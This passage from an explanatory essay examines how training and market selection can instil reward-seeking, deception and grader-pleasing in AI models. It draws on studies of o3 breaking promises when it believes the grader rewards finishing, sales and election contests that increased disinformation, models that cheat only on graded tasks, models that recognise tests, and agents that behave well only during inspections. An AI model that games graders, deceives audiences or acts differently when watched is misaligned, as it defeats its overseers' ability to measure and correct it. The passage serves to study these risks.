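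The starting mix matters even more when two motives earn the same reward. A grader can check whether a program is correct, but not whether the model wrote it to help the user or to please the grader. As long as both motives lead to the same programs, selection favours neither, and whichever was more common beforehand is likely to remain so. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence on the starting point, including a tendency for whatever starts out more common to become more so. This is a reason for developers to instil good motives before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

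### Learning to please the grader

Selection stops being neutral between the two motives when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this kind of conflict to test whether a model was serving the grader or the user. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed its abilities but included no safety training.

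The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In about 300 attempts for each copy, they broke the promise this often:

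| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

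The researchers found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, though the trend's strength varied between tasks. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leaders. On a set of short tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, not trained by them, that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

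This is some of the best evidence that selection can change more than an agent's skill, but it comes mainly from one company's models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3's training differed from that of the company's models in many ways, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered.

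Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to work out what earns reward.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they are split evenly among 1,000 kinds, each specialised trick has only ten chances, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward still has 10,000. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, finds that this habit, called reward-seeking, can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. In that model, multiplying the variety by a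 roughly constant factor can offset a tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start.

Developers usually vary training so that models learn general skills instead of narrow tricks. If the prediction is right, this variety makes models more effective but also encourages values the developers did not intend. A developer who avoided variety for this reason would probably produce a less capable model, so the caution would bring no market advantage.

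### Competing for an audience

In a market, agents also face rivals and an audience that chooses between them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models became more successful, they became less honest.

| Contest | Gain from training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
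| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention online | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The last contest nearly tripled the amount of disinformation. These changes appeared even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how much real people would reward a lie.

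In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by contrast, the user benefits from competition between misaligned providers, as long as some mix of their goals is close to her own. For example, a traveller might care equally about a flight's price and comfort, while one AI adviser only wants to sell cheap flights and another only comfortable ones. An equal mix of the advisers' goals matches the traveller's, so the condition holds. If the traveller also cares about safety and neither adviser does, no mix will match.

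The sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* earned their reward when the audience liked their message. No buyer used the product and warned others about its faults. In the more hopeful model, the user can try the AI systems before choosing one, and she judges them by how well she does with their help. She rejects a misleading adviser because its advice turns out badly.

A little checking by buyers could greatly change the first result. If the whole 6.3% gain in sales came from exaggeration, and every buyer who found out returned the product, the gain would vanish once about 6% of buyers found out. Voters are in a much worse position, because they can't vote a politician out until the next election and may never learn whether a particular claim was true.

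The contestants' interests also differ between the two papers. An adviser who sells comfortable flights gains by pointing out that the cheap one has no legroom. When sellers all want approval, their interests don't conflict over whether messages should be accurate, and each does best by pleasing the audience slightly more than the others do. Some could gain by exposing a rival's lies, but only if the audience believed the accusation more readily than the lie.

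Better tests alone may not prevent deception when AI models compete to pass them. Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that developers select by testing. Even with a high correlation of 0.8 between test scores and a model's true value, some deceptive beliefs became permanent in the population, though which ones varied. Deception fell substantially only when improved evaluators, adaptive tests and continued changes in the models were combined. A fixed test, however good, will never detect some lies, and those lies can spread by helping a model pass or simply by chance.

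What people reward can shape behaviour quite precisely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of AI copies that all face the same situation at the same time and survive only if they take the action people reward. Suppose that people keep the copies that finish a task in 70% of rounds, and the copies that stop to ask permission in the other 30%. A family whose copies always finish does well until the first round that rewards asking, which wipes it out. The family that grows fastest in the long run has 70% of its copies finish and 30% ask. A family with 90% of its copies finishing would fall behind it by about 14% a round on average.

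Selection drives behaviour towards the frequencies with which people reward it, much as the most successful gambler divides her bets according to the true odds. It therefore also reproduces people's mistakes. If people reward asking permission less often than they should, the surviving AI systems will ask less often than they should.

### Changed behaviour and changed goals

An agent can behave differently because it has learned a new fact, acquired a new habit or come to want something new. The model that copied wrong arithmetic answers might have formed the false belief that other people's suggestions are reliable, or it might have picked up a habit of copying without any such belief. Either could explain its behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the model cares about agreeing with people.

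In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the providers' behaviour improves while their goals stay as bad as before. A provider that wants to sell expensive flights gives honest advice because it would otherwise lose the customer. If its rivals closed, it would have no further reason to be honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the sellers' messages became less honest instead, but no one established that the models wanted to deceive.

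Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring a model's goals by changing only what it believes about the grader and observing how it behaves. But they say their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means, perhaps to avoid being changed. The two would act alike while the grader was watching. Without a grader, the first model would have no reason to do what its developers wanted, while the second could begin to pursue the goal it had all along.

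Changes learned in one setting also don't always spread to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler in unrelated conversations. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them easiest to pass by cheating. The model cheated eagerly on other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as an ordinary version would. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

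The model cheated only when its work was graded, which is hard to explain if the cheating reflected a new final goal. Better explanations seem to be a habit tied to graded tasks or a desire for good grades, which the model could not act on elsewhere. Which explanation is right affects what developers should do, because training on better tasks might remove a habit, but a model that wanted good grades could respond to the same training by learning what the new graders reward.

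Recent models cheat much less on some tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the startup Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several rivals' models cheated more than 10% of the time. Heavy training and fierce competition evidently don't force every developer to sell a model that cheats often. But Højmark and colleagues also describe models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they thought the testers wanted that. A low rate of cheating is therefore consistent with either an honest model or one that wanted to please Gray Swan.

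Suppose the inspectors who corrected 1% of the power-valuing agents' copies each round had only taught those copies not to seize power during inspections. The copies would still value power, so the transmission part for that goal would be zero. If they went on growing at 5%, the power-valuing share would go back to rising by 0.24 points a round, but the inspectors would record it as falling.
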